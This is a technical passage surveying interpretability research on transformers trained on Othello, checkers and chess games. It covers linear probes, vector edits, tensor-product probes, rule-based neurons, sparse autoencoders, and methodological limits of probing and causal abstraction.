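In a later comparison, the linear probes for black and white did worse than simple classifiers that never used the network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained these classifiers on summaries of the transcript. The fullest summary recorded who had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but ignored all flips. The classifier trained on it predicted black, white or empty with 80% accuracy, compared with 74% for a linear probe on the network's activations. For mine, yours or empty, the classifier scored 81% and the linear probe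 99%. The mine-or-yours probe must therefore be detecting the effect of flips, which is the hard part of tracking an Othello board.

Nanda and colleagues also found directions for the discs that the latest move had flipped. This was unexpected because a program would need the flips only if it updated the board one move at a time, and a transformer with eight layers cannot carry out 60 updates in a row. The network nevertheless uses this information. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of these discs reduced the errors, measured against the board without that flip, from 1.69 to 0.49.

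### Editing the board by adding a vector

If each value has its own direction, a much simpler edit should work. To change a disc from yours to mine, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square, p, to the residual stream at every layer:

x′ = x + αp

Here α sets the strength of the edit. They used Li and colleagues' scoring method and introduced a second task, erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

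| Average errors per case | Changing a disc's owner | Erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient descent with a nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding a vector from a linear probe | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The vector edit was at least as accurate as gradient descent and is better evidence about the form of the representation. Gradient descent can move the activation in any way that satisfies the probe, including ways that have little to do with how the network stores the board. The vector edit pushes every activation in the same direction for a given square and value, so its frequent success is strong evidence that later layers read the board along much the same direction.

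The edit worked well only if it covered enough layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest this may be because later layers still use information that earlier layers wrote before the edit, or because they partly undo the change.

### Late in the game

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account of the network, in which it first updates its representation of the board and then uses that representation to find the legal moves. If this account were complete, the network should always finish computing the board before it finishes computing the moves.

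Nanda and colleagues checked layer by layer whether the network computed the board before the legal moves. They used the linear probes to find the first layer at which all 64 squares were correct. They then applied the network's final output step to the activation after each layer, as if the network ended there, and found the first layer at which the top N moves were the N legal ones. From about move 30, the legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end of the game.

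Nanda and colleagues relaxed the requirement to 90% of the squares, and then to only the squares that make each legal move legal, in case the network does not need every square. The network still often computed the legal moves before the required squares.

A shortcut may explain this. Late in the game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so a rule such as "empty and surrounded by discs" could work well without the full board. The probes also become less accurate at this stage. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network relies less on the board because it has a shortcut, or learned the shortcut because it computes the board poorly.

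The board still affects late moves. For edits after move 30, the average number of errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may therefore use several methods at once, or make a quick guess in early layers and correct it later using the board.

Hazineh and colleagues found that edits had less effect late in the game, and suggested that the network might rely only on surface statistics at that stage. But they edited a single layer and compared the full set of output scores, while Nanda and colleagues edited every layer and counted errors in the top moves. A weaker influence of the board could show up in the first test but not in the second.

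The network also makes most of its mistakes on late moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves. It grew as the game went on and reached 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the very low error rate of the network's top prediction, because a network can rank a legal move first and still give some probability to illegal ones.

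Passes cause further mistakes. A player with no legal move misses a turn, but the transcript does not mark the pass, so the network has to infer it from the board. Garg found that the top prediction was legal 99.94% of the time overall but 98.67% of the time after a pass.

### Smaller and larger networks

Hazineh and colleagues repeated the comparison of labels on their own eight-layer network and got almost the same result, with about 75% accuracy for "black" and "white" and 99.5% for "mine" and "yours". They then trained smaller networks. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. They could also read the board from the one-layer networks about as accurately as from the first layer of the eight-layer one.

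Researchers tested whether a network used the board by taking two possible next moves from the same position. They ran the network on the second move, replaced the activation at one layer with an activation that encoded the board after the first move, and checked whether the output now resembled the output for the first move. In the eight-layer network, this worked in the middle layers but not in the last two, although the probes were near their most accurate there. The network has probably finished using the board to choose its moves by those layers. The edit had no such effect in the one-layer networks, so the board was readable but the network did not use it. A network with four layers and one attention head behaved much like the eight-layer one.

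In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral, on Othello games. After training on the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Pretraining on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello, especially when they had seen few games.

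Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, rather than probing individual squares, and measured how similar the activations were after mapping. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.69 to 0.97 across seven pairs of models. They regard this as stronger evidence for a board representation than the earlier probes provided.

That conclusion seems too strong. The models compared had seen only 20,000 games. After that much training on random games, 27% to 38% of their top predictions were illegal, so they cannot have been tracking the board well. Their activations could be similar because they had all learned the same simple statistics, such as which moves tend to occur early.

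### Checkers

In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained transformers on checkers transcripts. Their networks predicted one character at a time, so they also had to learn that "11-15" is a move from one square to another. Linear probes labelled each of the 32 squares that pieces can occupy as mine, yours or empty.

The best probe on the eight-layer network trained on human games reached 87% accuracy, compared with 76% for the same network with random weights. A network trained on random games also reached 87%, even though it rarely produced valid games. Joshi and colleagues did not edit any activations, so their result is much weaker than the Othello result.

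### Chess pieces and chess players

Chess is a better test of whether the Othello result extends to a harder game. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained networks with 8 and 16 layers to predict the next character in transcripts of 16 million human games. Earlier attempts to edit the board in the Othello network trained on human games had worked poorly, and Karvonen suspected that its training set of about 130,000 games was too small. The 16-layer chess network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest level.

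A chess square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece from either player, which gives 13 possible states. Karvonen trained separate probes for White's turns and Black's turns, so the player to move is constant for each probe, which avoids the problem with colours. The best linear probe identified a square's state with 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% on a network with random weights.

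Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move, such as a pawn on C2, and subtracted the direction for "my pawn on C2" from the residual stream, which should make the network behave as if the pawn were gone. Without the edit, only 41% of the network's moves were legal on the board without the piece, mostly because it kept moving the missing piece. The edit raised this to 92%. Some of the new moves put another piece on the square that the network now treated as empty, which would have been illegal on the real board. As a side effect, the probes read the other pawns less clearly after the edit.

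Human games contain another hidden variable, the skill of the players. A chess player's Elo rating rises with playing strength, and a network can predict human moves better if it estimates this rating. Unlike the piece on a square, skill is continuous.

Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's rating as a number. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on a network with random weights. The difference was modest because most of the players had ratings between 1,550 and 1,900, so even an uninformed guess would usually be fairly close.

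Karvonen then sorted players into two classes, those rated below 1,550 and those rated above 2,050, and left out everyone in between. A linear probe distinguished the two classes with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a model with random weights.

The network also used its estimate of player skill. Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and used the difference as a steering vector.

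| Win rate of the 16-layer network | Normal start | Start after 20 random moves |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 69.6% | 16.7% |
| Skill vector added | 72.3% | 43.2% |
| Skill vector subtracted | 11.9% | 5.9% |

The gain may be large after random moves because these moves look like the play of weak players, so the network continues the game as a weak player would. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill, which supports this explanation.

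Linear board representations recur across games, architectures and model sizes, and *MetaOthello* (2026) argues that this reflects a general property of how sequence models track hidden states. It extends the method to versions of Othello with different rules, so the same moves lead to different boards.

### Labels chosen in advance

For Othello and chess, these experiments show that a discrete value can be read and changed along a direction, and that changing it affects later moves as the rules predict. They leave open whether the network's own representation is discrete.

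The researchers chose the possible answers before they trained the probes. Every label in an Othello probe's training data is "mine", "yours" or "empty", and the probe has to divide its probability among those three. If an activation lay halfway between "mine" and "yours", the probe would give each about 50%, which would look like an uncertain reading of a discrete value. The probe would be just as accurate if the network represented a continuous quantity, such as how likely a disc is to be mine, as long as that quantity was usually close to one extreme or the other.

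The edits also leave open whether the predictions change gradually as an activation moves or switch suddenly at some point. The strength α can take any value, but the researchers looked for values that produced the right moves and reported how often the edit succeeded, and success rates cannot answer this question. In Karvonen's experiment, choosing the best strength separately for each position raised the share of legal moves from 92% to about 98%, so the distance that an activation has to move varies between positions.

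Labeling pieces as black or white had already misled researchers by making a linear representation look nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. In their hypothetical example, a network that computes gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity that appears in Newton's law.

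Karvonen's two skill probes show the same problem in telling discrete variables from continuous ones. The two-class probe would have worked equally well if the network had stored only "strong" or "weak", because its data contained no players in the middle. Only the probe that predicted the rating as a number could have detected values in between, and it did 65 points better on the trained network than on one with random weights.

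## How neurons and directions build the board state

Linear probes describe Othello-GPT's board as a list of 192 directions, one for each combination of a square and a value. The network might still build these directions from shared parts. Its layers also have to write information along these directions and use it to predict moves.

### Roles and fillers

Smolensky's tensor product representations describe a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler, and combine a vector for each role with a vector for its filler. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "cats chase dogs", where "cats" fills the role of subject and "dogs" the role of object. On an Othello board, the squares are the roles, and the three values empty, mine and yours are the fillers.

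Every role s has a vector rₛ and every filler has a vector f. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies each number in the role vector by each number in the filler vector and arranges the products in a grid, called the outer product. The whole board is the sum of these grids:

B = Σ rₛ f(s)ᵀ

Here f(s) is the vector for the value of square s, and the sum runs over all the squares.

Two squares are enough to see how this works. Suppose that C4 is mine and D3 is empty, with these vectors:

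mine = (1, 1), yours = (1, −1), empty = (−1, 0)

C4 = (1, 1), D3 = (1, −1)

The grid for "C4 is mine" has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and the grid for "D3 is empty" has the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Their sum, B, has the rows (0, 1) and (2, 1). Unbinding reads a square from B by multiplying each row by the matching number in the square's role vector and adding the results. For C4 this gives (0, 1) + (2, 1) = (2, 2), which is twice the vector for "mine". For D3 it gives (0, 1) − (2, 1) = (−2, 0), which is twice the vector for "empty".

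Zhang and McCoy show that exact unbinding is possible whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. In two dimensions, at most two vectors can be independent. If a third square, E6, is yours and has the role vector (1.4, −0.2), the rows of B become (1.4, −0.4) and (1.8, 1.2). C4 is still read as mine. The reading for D3 is now (−0.4, −1.6), which has a dot product of 1.2 with "yours" and 0.4 with "empty", so D3 is wrongly read as yours. With many dimensions, roles can overlap much less, and McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can then remain accurate even if the roles are not independent.

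### A tensor product probe

Lee and colleagues, who found that two dimensions were enough for the three values of a square, obtained this result with a probe that has the tensor product form. A learned linear map M turns the network's activation into a grid B, and the probe then scores every combination of a square s and a value c:

score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

Training adjusts M, the 64 role vectors, and the three filler vectors together. With 52 dimensions for roles and two for fillers, the probe read the board with 99% accuracy, as did the ordinary linear probes.

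Two filler dimensions are enough for three values because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and three scores have only two independent differences. Accuracy fell with one filler dimension.

The probe has 56,582 parameters, about 57.5% of the linear probes' 98,304. Much of this reduction would be possible for any network, because using two dimensions per square instead of three removes a third of the linear probes' parameters. Only the further reduction from 64 role dimensions to 52 depends on how Othello-GPT arranges the squares.

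Lee and colleagues also tested whether any compression of the linear probes would work as well as the tensor product probe. They replaced the linear probes' weights with the closest approximation that uses only k independent directions. Accuracy was 85% at k = 80, which gives about the same number of parameters as the tensor product probe, and 99% at k = 120, which gives 50% more.

This comparison somewhat favours the tensor product probe. Lee and colleagues trained that probe for accuracy, whereas the compression only keeps the weights close to their original values. The grid B also has 52 × 2 = 104 numbers, so the probe uses more directions than the compression at k = 80. The result still shows that the 192 directions have a regular structure, since the probe can specify all of them with one small vector per square and three shared vectors for the values.

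### Local or distributed roles

The number of role dimensions determines which kind of code the probe uses. With 64 dimensions, every square can have a role vector perpendicular to all the others. The probe then uses a local code, with a separate pair of dimensions for each square, and is equivalent to the linear probes. Lee and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying out the tensor product probe's parameters to get one direction for each square and value. These directions were almost identical to those of the linear probes.

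With fewer than 64 dimensions, the squares have to share them, so each role vector overlaps with some of the others, as E6 did with D3, and the code is distributed. The directions were still very similar to those of the linear probes. The same network therefore supports both descriptions with almost equal accuracy, and the researcher chooses between them by setting the size of the probe.

A third version of the probe gives each row and each column of the board its own vector and represents each square as a combination of its row and column vectors. The row vectors were nearly perpendicular when rows and columns had eight dimensions each, but they overlapped with fewer.

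### Neighbouring squares

In the 52-dimensional probe, squares that are close together on the board tend to have similar role vectors. For each square with n neighbours on the board, Lee and colleagues found the n role vectors nearest to its own. About 60% of these belonged to the square's neighbours, and most of the rest to other squares on the same row, column or diagonal.

Some of this pattern could come from the game itself, because neighbouring squares often have related contents. Lee and colleagues therefore trained two comparison probes. One used real Othello boards but replaced the network's activations with sums of random vectors, one for each square and value. The other used boards with each square filled independently at random. The distance between squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation (R²) in similarity between role vectors for Othello-GPT, 24% for the random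 vectors and 3% for the random boards.

The game alone thus produces some of the board-like arrangement, but the network seems to add more. The exact figures need caution because the factors are not unique. Stretching or rotating the filler or role vectors leaves every score unchanged if M is adjusted to compensate. Cao and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on activations from the sixth layer and reached 99.2% accuracy, compared with 99.4% for linear probes. When they repeated the training from different random starts, an angle between the filler vectors moved from 131° to 105° while accuracy stayed the same. The similarities between role vectors can change in the same way. The two comparison probes help because they went through the same training.

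Lee and colleagues also edited the board through the tensor product form, replacing the grid for a square's old value with the grid for a new one. The predicted moves then matched the edited board almost perfectly, even after several changes at once. But edits with the linear probes worked as well, as one would expect if both use nearly the same directions. The edits therefore cannot show which description is closer to how the network works. Lee and colleagues say they do not claim that Othello-GPT computes tensor products or has separate subspaces for squares and colours.

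The Othello edits changed only a few squares in an activation the network had already produced. McCoy and colleagues used a stricter test on other networks. They built whole activations from the formula, substituted them for the network's own, and checked whether the output stayed correct. Zhang and McCoy ran this test on small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, and the output was correct 99.97% of the time. In these networks, a formula with separate vectors for places and contents can supply everything the later computation needs.

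### Neurons that follow local rules

The board directions lie in the residual stream, and MLP neurons help to write them. Othello-GPT has 2,048 of these neurons in each layer. Each neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. If the output vector points along a probe's direction for "C4 is yours", the neuron pushes the representation of C4 towards "yours" whenever it is active.

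In 2024, researchers traced some of these neurons by hand. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes one of their examples, neuron 421 in the second layer. It follows this rule:

If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 both hold discs, move B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

The rule makes sense because the turn has just passed to the other player. If the move at A4 enclosed the discs on B4 and C4 between it and another disc of the mover's colour on D4, all four discs now belong to the opponent of the player about to move.

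But the rule is only approximate. It requires discs on B4 and C4, whoever owns them, so the neuron can push squares towards "yours" that are in fact mine. The network then takes more layers to reach the right answer. The rule also applies only to this one line of squares. A neuron in the first layer supplies part of the condition by suppressing neuron 421 when B4 is empty.

The researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT computes the board by adding up many independent rules of this kind, rather than by using a single compact procedure. The readings for individual squares support this view, since they rise and fall repeatedly over the first five layers, as they would if imperfect rules kept correcting each other. The researchers could not rule out that the network also has a more general procedure.

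Other neurons use the finished board to find legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that each make a particular move legal. In the fifth to seventh layers, neurons that each respond to patterns for a single move detect about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. In the last layer, similar neurons lower the move's probability instead of raising it, perhaps because the training games were random, so all legal moves should be equally likely.

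A neuron can turn directions into a rule with simple arithmetic. Suppose it reads three board directions, for "C4 is empty", "D4 is yours" and "E4 is mine", and each reading is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. If the neuron adds the readings and subtracts 2.5, the total is 0.5 when all three statements are true and negative otherwise. After ReLU, the neuron is active only when C4 is a legal move along that line, so it behaves like a logical "and" even though its input is a sum of graded quantities.

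### Testing the rules with decision trees

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* replaces manual tracing with an automatic search. For every neuron, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the true state of the game. The tree could use the value of each square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. It applied up to four yes-or-no tests in sequence, such as whether E3 is "yours", and then output a predicted activation.

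In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They did better than linear formulas with few inputs, which cannot express a rule that requires two conditions at once. Many of the remaining neurons may follow rules that need more than four questions, and others may respond to continuous quantities or work only in groups.

A tree with four questions has at most 16 possible outputs, so 16 fixed levels capture most of the activity of nearly half the neurons in this layer. This is better evidence of discrete processing than an accurate probe, because a probe has to sort its readings into the given labels, while a neuron's activation could have taken any value. But a tree that just passes the threshold leaves almost 30% of the variation unexplained. The trees also don't show how a neuron would respond to in-between values, because real games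 contain none.

To test whether the network relies on these neurons, the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with the trees' predictions in several layers at once. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. Accuracy dropped sharply when they instead removed the neurons or fixed them at their average activation, especially in the sixth and seventh layers.

A second experiment tested individual rules. For each of the 60 squares where a player can move, the researchers chose two patterns that make the move legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They used the trees to find the neurons that respond to one of the patterns and set those neurons to zero. If the trees describe the neurons correctly, the network's confidence in the move should fall when that pattern makes it legal, but fall much less when only the other pattern makes it legal.

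| Effect on the move's probability | Matching pattern, all 60 squares | Other pattern, all 60 squares | Matching pattern, 48 outer squares | Other pattern, 48 outer squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The effect was stronger for the matching pattern on every measure, by a factor ranging from about two for the average drop to about ten for the largest drops on the outer squares. The 12 squares around the centre seem to share more of their neurons.

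Even with the matching pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in over 70% of cases, so the network must have other ways to recognise the pattern. Its top predictions also stayed legal more than 99% of the time, but this is a weak measure here, because a legal move can lose much of its probability and still rank above the illegal ones.

### Sparse autoencoders and known board facts

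Probes and decision trees both start from facts that a researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for directions without any labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few of them plus a constant vector b:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

The strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, called features, are never negative. Training reduces the approximation error and uses a penalty to keep most features at zero.

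For board games, we can list much of what a good dictionary of features should contain, whereas nobody has a full list for a language model. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 autoencoders each on the Othello network and a chess network. The dictionaries had 4,096 or 8,192 directions, for activations of 512 numbers. They then compared the features with facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on F3".

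They scored the features by F1, which combines precision (how often the fact is true when the feature is on) with recall (how often the feature is on when the fact is true). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is 1 only if both are perfect. There are two measures:

- Coverage takes the single best feature for each fact and averages the F1 scores over all facts.
- Board reconstruction uses all features together. It keeps those that indicate a fact with at least 95% precision, then predicts the fact on new games whenever any of them is on.

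| Best scores | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Together, the features represent most of the board, but rarely with one feature per fact. Karvonen and colleagues found many features for configurations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Such a feature reliably indicates the pawn but misses every position where the pawn is on e4 without the knight on f3. Suppose that three features each detect a different third of the positions with a pawn on e4, with no false positives. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of ⅓, so its F1 is 0.5, as coverage would be. Together they identify the pawn every time, so reconstruction would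 be 1.

The autoencoder's training method may encourage features that represent whole configurations. Dozens of squares hold a disc or piece at once, so a dictionary with one feature per square would need dozens of active features. Using a single feature for a common configuration lowers the penalty on active features. The configurations might therefore reflect this penalty more than the units the network itself uses.

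The scores also depend on what counts as a fact. For chess, Karvonen and colleagues left out pieces on their starting squares. An autoencoder on the first layer, which contains little information about the board, scored 0.52 at reconstructing it when those pieces were included and 0.01 when they were not. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that low coverage is informative only if the network represents the fact. The best single feature for a fork, an attack on two pieces at once, had an F1 of 0.38, but even a linear probe reached only 0.68.

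For Othello, the gap in coverage may be smaller than it looks. Cao and colleagues point out that the scoring program averages over 192 facts but scores only the 128 that concern discs, so Othello coverage cannot exceed 0.667. A coverage of 0.52 is therefore 78% of the maximum. The correction does not apply to chess.

Later autoencoders still score below the probes. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found no significant difference between a new design and four older ones on the two measures. Cao and colleagues compared eight designs on Othello and found reconstruction scores from 0.46 to 0.94. The results are compatible because the Matryoshka paper compared each design's best scores, mostly reached with fewer than 150 active features, while Cao and colleagues set all eight designs to around 220.

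A dictionary can also contain features for facts missing from the researchers' list. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) found features in the middle layers of an Othello network that predicted whether a disc was safe from being flipped for the rest of the game. These features varied between training runs, so they may instead detect simpler things that correlate with safety, such as discs in corners and along edges.

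### How the board is spread over neurons

The board representation is distributed across neurons in the sense that Hinton and colleagues defined. Neuron 421 changes the reading of three squares, and if the local-rules account is right, many neurons contribute to the reading of each square. The neurons that detect legal moves are closer to a local code because many of them each detect a single move. But several can detect the same move, and removing some of them rarely eliminates that move.

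The board is much closer to a local code when measured by directions. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* trained a probe for each square on activations from the sixth layer, with 99.4% accuracy. It then removed the two dimensions the probe used and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, no better than guessing among three values, so the network has no second linear copy of a square's value elsewhere in the activation at that layer.

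How far a network spreads information over its neurons also depends on how many it has. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained chess networks of different widths and measured the coverage of their MLP neurons directly, without an autoencoder. A network with 8,192 neurons per layer scored 0.53, while an autoencoder on a network with 2,048 neurons per layer, with about the same total number of parameters, scored 0.45. Limiting how many neurons were active at once usually raised coverage further, but the strictest limits were not always the best. Yang and colleagues suggest that a wide network has room to give more features their own neurons.

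## What a probe assumes about the variable it reads

Every probe gives its output in a fixed form. A classifier sorts activations into the researcher's labels, while a regression returns a number. A classifier can score perfectly on a continuous representation, and a regression can do so on a discrete one, so a perfect score is little evidence about whether the network's own representation is discrete.

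### Seven arcs and seven points

Suppose that a network represents the time of the week as an angle θ, and that its activations lie evenly round a circle:

x = (cos θ, sin θ)

A researcher divides the circle into seven equal arcs, one for each day, with centres at the angles 2πk/7 for k from 0 to 6. A linear classifier needs one weight vector for each day, and a vector pointing at the centre of that day's arc will do:

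score of day k = cos θ cos(2πk/7) + sin θ sin(2πk/7) = cos(θ − 2πk/7)

The nearest centre always gets the highest score, so the classifier is right 100% of the time, even though the activations form no clusters. Each arc is 51.4° wide, and the boundary between the first two is at 25.7°. An activation at 25° scores 0.906 for the first arc and 0.895 for the second. An activation at 26° scores 0.899 and 0.903, so it gets a different label although the two activations are almost identical.

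Now suppose the activations occur only at the seven centres, and the researcher trains a linear regression to predict the sine and cosine of the angle. The activation already consists of these two numbers, so the regression only has to copy them and makes no errors. The fit is as good as on the full circle, even though no activations lie between the seven points.

The regression can succeed even when the activations don't lie on a circle. If the network has one neuron for each day, the regression can give neuron k the weights cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7), which place every day correctly on a circle that does not exist in the activations. It could do the same for any of the 7! = 5,040 orders of the days. If the seven activations are instead the corners of a regular heptagon in a plane, a linear regression can fit only 14 of these orders exactly, the rotations and reflections of the true one.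 Refitting the regression with the days shuffled therefore shows whether the network arranges them in a ring.

Another check is to leave one day out of the regression's training data. A regression on the heptagon still places the missing day correctly. If each day has its own neuron, the missing day's neuron never gets a trained weight, so a regression without a constant term puts that day at the centre of the circle.

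Neither check shows what happens between the days. A regression can at least return values in between, while a classifier discards them, as with the two probes for chess skill. But if the data contain only seven days, the regression's readings will fall at seven angles however the network works. To learn more, one has to move activations into the gaps between those angles.

### What the probe learns by itself

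The regression on seven separate neurons succeeded by memorising a position for each day. A probe with more capacity can memorise much more, and its accuracy then partly reflects what the probe memorised rather than what the network represents.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed comparing a probe's accuracy on a real task with its accuracy on a control task. Their probes read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

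A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was only 0.1 points better on the real task but much better at memorising. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered the control score to 80.6% and the real score only to 97.2%.

Hewitt and Liang also used the baseline of an untrained network. They kept ELMo's trained vectors for single words and passed them through a recurrent network with random weights:

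| Linear probe on | Parts of speech | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% |

The probe is hardly more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the untrained network. But the word's identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe probably relies more on what ELMo has computed from the context.

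The table also shows that the same kind of probe gets different control scores on different activations. This is a weakness of control tasks, because the scores do not measure the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection after finding that a prompt-based method scored 74.48% on a control task, although other tests indicated that the method was highly selective.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the length of a message. Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability p, that label costs −log₂ p bits. A label predicted with 50% confidence costs one bit, and one predicted with 99% confidence costs about 0.01. But Bob does not have the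 probe, so its cost also counts. Voita and Titov calculated the total in two ways:

- The variational code adds the cost of sending the probe's weights. Weights that need little precision are cheap.
- The online code never sends the weights. Alice sends a small batch of labels without a probe, both sides train the same probe on it, and Alice uses this probe to encode the next batch. They then retrain on everything sent so far. The message is short if the probe learns the rule from few examples.

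On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% for real parts of speech and 91.9% for random ones. The variational code took 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the random ones, while the online code took 96 and 515. On the vectors for single words, accuracy was higher for the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was still longer (267 kilobits against 163). The real labels had the shorter code in all ten probe designs, although accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them.

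Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. If the aim is to measure how much information the activations contain about a property, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. They also show that this aim has an awkward consequence, because activations computed from a sentence cannot contain more information about its grammar than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much.

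In Othello, the sequence of moves fully determines the board. An unlimited probe could therefore compute the board by replaying the game, and its success would show only that the activations preserve the moves. Probing is informative because it measures how easily a probe can extract the board, which requires a limit on the probe or a penalty on its complexity. Researchers then have to define "easily", as Pimentel and colleagues point out.

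None of these methods tests for discreteness. The seven arcs would pass them all, because seven weight vectors make a short message and random labels for many small pieces of the circle would be much harder to fit. Passing would show that the labels match how the activations are arranged, but the researcher could still have imposed the boundaries between the arcs.

### Maps that can align anything

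*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions, which test what the network uses, do not solve the problem if the researcher may choose any map from activations to variables.

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. An invertible map φ turns the network's activation into a new list of numbers and assigns some of them to each variable of the algorithm. The researcher runs the network on two inputs and replaces one variable's numbers in the first run with those from the second. The researcher then converts the result back with the inverse of φ and lets the first run continue. The test succeeds if the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

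Choosing φ, the map applied to the activation, means assuming something about how the network encodes variables. If φ leaves the activation unchanged, the probe assumes that each variable has its own neurons, and if φ is a rotation, it assumes that each variable has its own directions. A nonlinear φ allows almost any encoding.

Sutter and colleagues proved that some φ makes the test succeed perfectly for any algorithm that solves the task, under five assumptions:

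1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as sentences can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The algorithm's steps can be matched to the network's layers in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof uses the fact that an activation can uniquely identify its input. A flexible enough map can therefore convert the activation into the values that the algorithm would compute for that input. After the replacement, it can convert the new values into an activation that produces the required output. The map then contains the algorithm's structure, even if the network does not.

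Trained maps came close to this in practice, even on networks that could not do the task. One experiment used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Nonlinear maps perfectly aligned a simple algorithm for this task with untrained language models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. When the map was a rotation instead, the alignment became nearly perfect only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and it improved roughly as the model learned the task.

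For discreteness, the freedom is just as damaging. Take the even circle of activations and move each one to the angle

θ′ = θ − (0.95/7) sin 7θ

This map is invertible, since θ′ always increases with θ. But it squeezes the circle by a factor of 20 at the centre of each arc and stretches it by a factor of 1.95 at the boundaries. Activations that were spread evenly around the circle become 39 times as dense at the centres as at the boundaries, so they look like seven clusters. The inverse map would spread them evenly again. A linear map can't produce seven dense patches from an even circle, because it can only turn the circle into an ellipse or flatten it to a line.

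Restricting φ to linear maps therefore restores some meaning, if there is reason to think the network uses directions. Other options are to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, or to require it to work on new cases. A nonlinear map failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names that it had not seen in training. They know of no principled rule for choosing among these restrictions. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself. Comparing results with those from the untrained network is a useful minimum test here too.

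### Positions stored by magnitude

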